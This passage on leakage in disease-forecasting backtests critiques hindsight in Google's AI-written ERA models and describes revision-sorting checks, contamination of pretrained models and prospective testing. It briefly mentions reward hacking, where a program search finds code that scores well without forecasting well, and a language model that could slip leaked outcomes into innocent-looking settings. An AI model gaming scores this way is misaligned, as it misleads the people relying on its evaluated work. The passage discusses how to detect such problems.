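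Aygün and colleagues ran ERA at every origin on data downloaded on 1 May 2025. They disclosed in their methods section that this ignored differences from the data available on each forecast date. The ensemble they compared ERA with combined forecasts that teams had made during the season, using the data the CDC had published by then. ERA's forecasts for December therefore started from counts that included corrections up to May, which the teams in the ensemble did not have.

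The formula at the start of this section shows that a little hindsight could produce that result. The apparent ratio is 26/29, or 0.90. If finalised data improved the ERA models' scores by 10%, the largest effect McDonald and colleagues found, the fair ratio would be about 1. This calculation can't establish what happened, because the effect depends on the model and the data.

The search itself may have increased the advantage. ERA selected programs by their scores on finalised data, where the latest count is reliable, so it would tend to favour programs that follow that count closely. In live use, a program needs to allow for a count of 160 that will later be revised to 200. ERA did not select for this ability, because the finalised data contained only the 200.

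Plots of forecasts against observed counts can't rule out leakage, because a forecast that starts from a corrected count will follow the final curve more closely, just as a better forecast would. The supplement shows such plots for five places, but they can't establish the caption's claim that the better scores came from predictive accuracy "rather than statistical artifacts".

Aygün and colleagues also used ERA to recreate eight of the hub's models from short descriptions, and six of the new versions beat the originals. Again, the originals had used live data and the new versions used finalised data, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from better code rather than better data. Running the original code on the May download would have shown how much the data alone contributed.

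The claim that 14 AI-written models beat the ensemble rests on three forecast dates, 5, 12 and 19 April 2025. The best of them, a hybrid of two existing methods, had a mean WIS of 11.63, against 12.85 for the ensemble. The version of ERA that had won over the whole season scored 14.39 on those dates, 12% worse than the ensemble. By 1 May, the April counts had been open to revision for only a few weeks, so hindsight would have helped less than in winter. Three consecutive weeks are too few to show that this is why ERA did worse.

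### Sorting the forecasts by later revisions

A later reanalysis of the ERA forecasts concluded that their lead came from information leakage, caused by a backtest that ignored data revisions. If a model's lead comes from leaked revisions, it should be largest where the revisions were largest and disappear where the data hardly changed. Sorting the forecasts by revision size is therefore a simple way to look for this leakage.

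A few badly incomplete counts can determine the result of a comparison of average scores even if most counts hardly change, so it also helps to check how much each forecast contributed to the gain.

The same check works for any backtest whose rivals made their forecasts live:

1. For each place and origin, find the last count in the vintage, v, and the value that the backtest used for the same week, f. Calculate the size of the revision as |f − v|/v. If v is zero or very small, use the difference between log(f + 1) and log(v + 1) instead.
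2. Sort the forecasts into groups by the size of the revision, with limits chosen before looking at the scores. Keep all horizons from the same place and origin together.
3. Within each group, divide the model's mean WIS by the rival's, using only forecasts that both made.
4. Add up the differences in WIS to see how much of the total gain each group contributed, and list the largest individual contributions.
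5. Estimate the uncertainty of each ratio by resampling blocks of origins, since a single reporting failure can affect several consecutive weeks.

Here is how the result might look for an invented model:

| Later revision of the last count | Share of forecasts | Rival's mean WIS | Model's mean WIS | Ratio | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 60% | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 0% |
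| 1% to 10% | 30% | 40 | 38 | 0.95 | 20% |
| More than 10% | 10% | 100 | 76 | 0.76 | 80% |
| All forecasts | 100% | 40 | 37 | 0.93 | 100% |

The model is about 7% better than its rival overall, but it is no better in most weeks. A tenth of the forecasts produced four fifths of the gain. If the ratio were about 0.93 in every group, leaked revisions would be a much less likely explanation.

A model that estimates growth depends on the second-to-last count as well as the last, and in the example a change in either one alters the forecast. For such models, the tester can run the method on both versions of the data and sort the forecasts by how far the median moves. This directly measures how much the revisions affected the model, but it requires the data vintages and working code.

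### Why the sorting test can mislead

Large revisions are more common in places with unreliable reporting, around holidays and when hospitals are overwhelmed, and a model could be better than its rivals in those conditions for legitimate reasons. Comparing revised and unrevised weeks within the same place and season accounts for some of these conditions, but the groups soon become very small.

A good nowcast produces the same pattern without any leakage. Suppose two models run live and only one corrects for incomplete counts. They make similar forecasts when the counts are nearly complete, but the model with the correction does much better when many reports are missing. Its relative WIS therefore falls as the revisions grow, even though it used no future data. A tester who finds this pattern in a model with a nowcast needs to check which data the model used.

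An even ratio across the groups doesn't prove that the backtest is clean either. Tuning the model on the test season may have improved its scores equally in all weeks. The sorting also doesn't reveal whether a backtest ignores latency.

Rerunning the model on vintages is a stronger test because it changes only the data. The tester keeps the code, origins, horizons and scoring target the same, and replaces each training set and input with the version available at the origin. If the model uses random numbers, as neural networks usually do, several runs with different random seeds show how much the score varies by chance. The WIS on finalised data divided by the WIS on vintages then measures the hindsight effect for that model.

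The rerun has to include every step that used the data. For ERA, that would mean repeating the search for programs at each forecasting period and scoring the candidates with forecasts made from vintages. Rerunning only the winning programs would show how those programs would have done live, but it could underestimate the system, because a search on vintages might have found programs that handle incomplete counts better.

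If there are no vintages, a rough check is to run a simple hub model with public code on the finalised data. Suppose it scores 8% better than its live forecasts did. If a new model run on the same finalised data beats the hub's live forecasts by 8%, that is very little evidence that the new model is better. The check can't give an exact correction for the new model, which may depend more or less on the latest counts than the hub model does.

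### Models that may have seen the outcomes

Even perfect vintages can't prevent leakage from a pretrained model. Companies train general forecasting models on large collections of time series, and users apply them to new series without refitting them. If a model's training data included COVID-19 admissions up to 2025, the model may have learned what happened after a forecast origin in 2024.

In *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms of this leakage. A model may have trained on the values it has to predict, which directly inflates its accuracy. Or it may have trained only on the earlier part of the series, which doesn't reveal the outcome but means the test no longer shows how the model performs on a series it has never seen.

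The benchmark relies on developers to report which data sets their models trained on. The reported overlap ranged from 0% of the tasks for Chronos-2, the top-ranked model, to 28% for Moirai-2.0. Shchur and colleagues replace a model's scores on overlapping tasks with those of an older model that has no overlap. As a check, they left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped all ten tasks that any other model had trained on, and the ranking of the remaining models stayed the same. That is reassuring about the reported overlap, but the check can't detect overlap that developers missed or left out.

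Their definition of overlap is also limited to data at the same frequency, which matters for disease counts. Someone could train a model on daily admissions and test it on weekly admissions without declaring any overlap, even though the weekly totals are sums of the daily counts.

Outsiders can't yet check these reports reliably. Shchur and colleagues explain that detecting whether a model was trained on a particular series is still an open research problem, and is even harder for numbers than for text. Aygün and colleagues mention that GIFT-Eval, another forecasting benchmark, changed its rules in August 2025 because of widespread test-data leakage in pretrained models.

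A language model that writes forecasting code can leak information less obviously. Its training data may include reports about the test season, which could lead it to choose a seasonal curve that peaks in the right week. The program would look like an ordinary statistical model and could pass every check on its input data. Reading the code for suspicious dates or constants helps, but a setting influenced by those reports can look like an ordinary modelling choice.

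The tester can compare the model's results before and after the date its training data end. If the model's relative WIS is 0.80 before that date and 1.00 after it, leakage is a plausible explanation, though the later period may just have suited the baseline better. The date must take into account any later training, because developers sometimes update a model without changing its name.

### Testing on outcomes that don't exist yet

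A prospective test, in which the forecaster commits to forecasts before the outcomes exist, rules out leakage of those outcomes from any source. It also removes the need to guess what a forecaster would have known. Bracher and colleagues argue in their German and Polish study that some benefit of hindsight remains even when a retrospective test imitates delayed and noisy data. For example, a researcher designing a model in 2026 knows that new variants caused large waves and will probably build a model that can handle them, even if the test uses only archived vintages of the data.

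Live forecasting also tests how forecasters handle problems that a backtest tends to leave out. A data download may fail an hour before the deadline, or an agency may change its file format. Someone then has to decide what to submit without knowing whether a strange count is an error. A backtest can include rules only for the problems that the tester knows about.

*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of Google's AI-written models, using live forecasts for the 2025–26 US season. An ensemble of these models consistently matched or outperformed the CDC hubs' ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in infants and older people. It did so for RSV despite having little past data.

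CDC's flu forecast file for 14 February 2026 includes a Google model, Google_SAI-FluEns (CDC, 2026). Google Research says the company joined the live COVID-19 and RSV hubs in late 2025. Google Research's May 2026 post, *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, shows Google's forecasts with the best season-average accuracy for all three viruses.

Nicholas Reich, who runs the public flu and COVID-19 leaderboards, is a consultant on Google's project and a co-author of the paper. RSV had no public leaderboard as of April 2026, and Google relied on its own analysis. These ties matter less than they would in a backtest, because anyone with the submitted forecasts and the later counts can recalculate the scores.

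The live results are strong evidence that AI-written models can compete with the best human teams without hindsight. They don't confirm the 10% lead in the earlier backtest, because the season and the system were different. Martinson and colleagues found that scoring candidate programs on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking, in which a search finds programs that score well without doing the task well. They also added an automated judge to check that each program followed the scientific theory it was meant to use. Running the 2024–25 version on vintages from that season would still be the most direct way to measure how much of its lead was real.

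The main drawback of prospective testing is the time it takes. Shchur and colleagues consider it unsuitable for developing models, since researchers would have to wait months to learn whether a change had helped. One season also gives limited evidence. In the earlier example with overlapping four-week forecasts, a model's average advantage was 6 and the differences in scores had a standard deviation of 15. An advantage of that size would reach two standard errors only after about 100 weekly origins, or nearly two years of forecasts.

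It therefore makes sense to develop a model on vintages and then test the finished version live. If the relative WIS was 0.85 in the backtest and is 0.98 over a season of live forecasts, the tester should look for leakage or overfitting, while allowing for the uncertainty in both figures. The live test should use a fixed version of the model, or at least record every change. Otherwise the score also reflects the team's adjustments during the test, and another user who installs the final version may get different results.

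Researchers can still make live forecasts look better than they were by choosing the comparison after the results are in. Someone who submits five models can write up only the best one, or leave out the horizons where it did badly. Preregistration limits this by putting the evaluation plan on public record before the results exist, so readers can check the published comparison against it. Bracher and colleagues deposited their protocol on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts, and the study ran until 19 December.

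A useful plan specifies the models, places, dates and horizons, the score, the version of the counts used for scoring, the rule for missing forecasts, and the main comparison. Writing the same plan for a backtest still discourages changes made after seeing the scores. But it can't prove that nobody had looked at the outcomes beforehand, because they were already available when the researcher wrote the plan.
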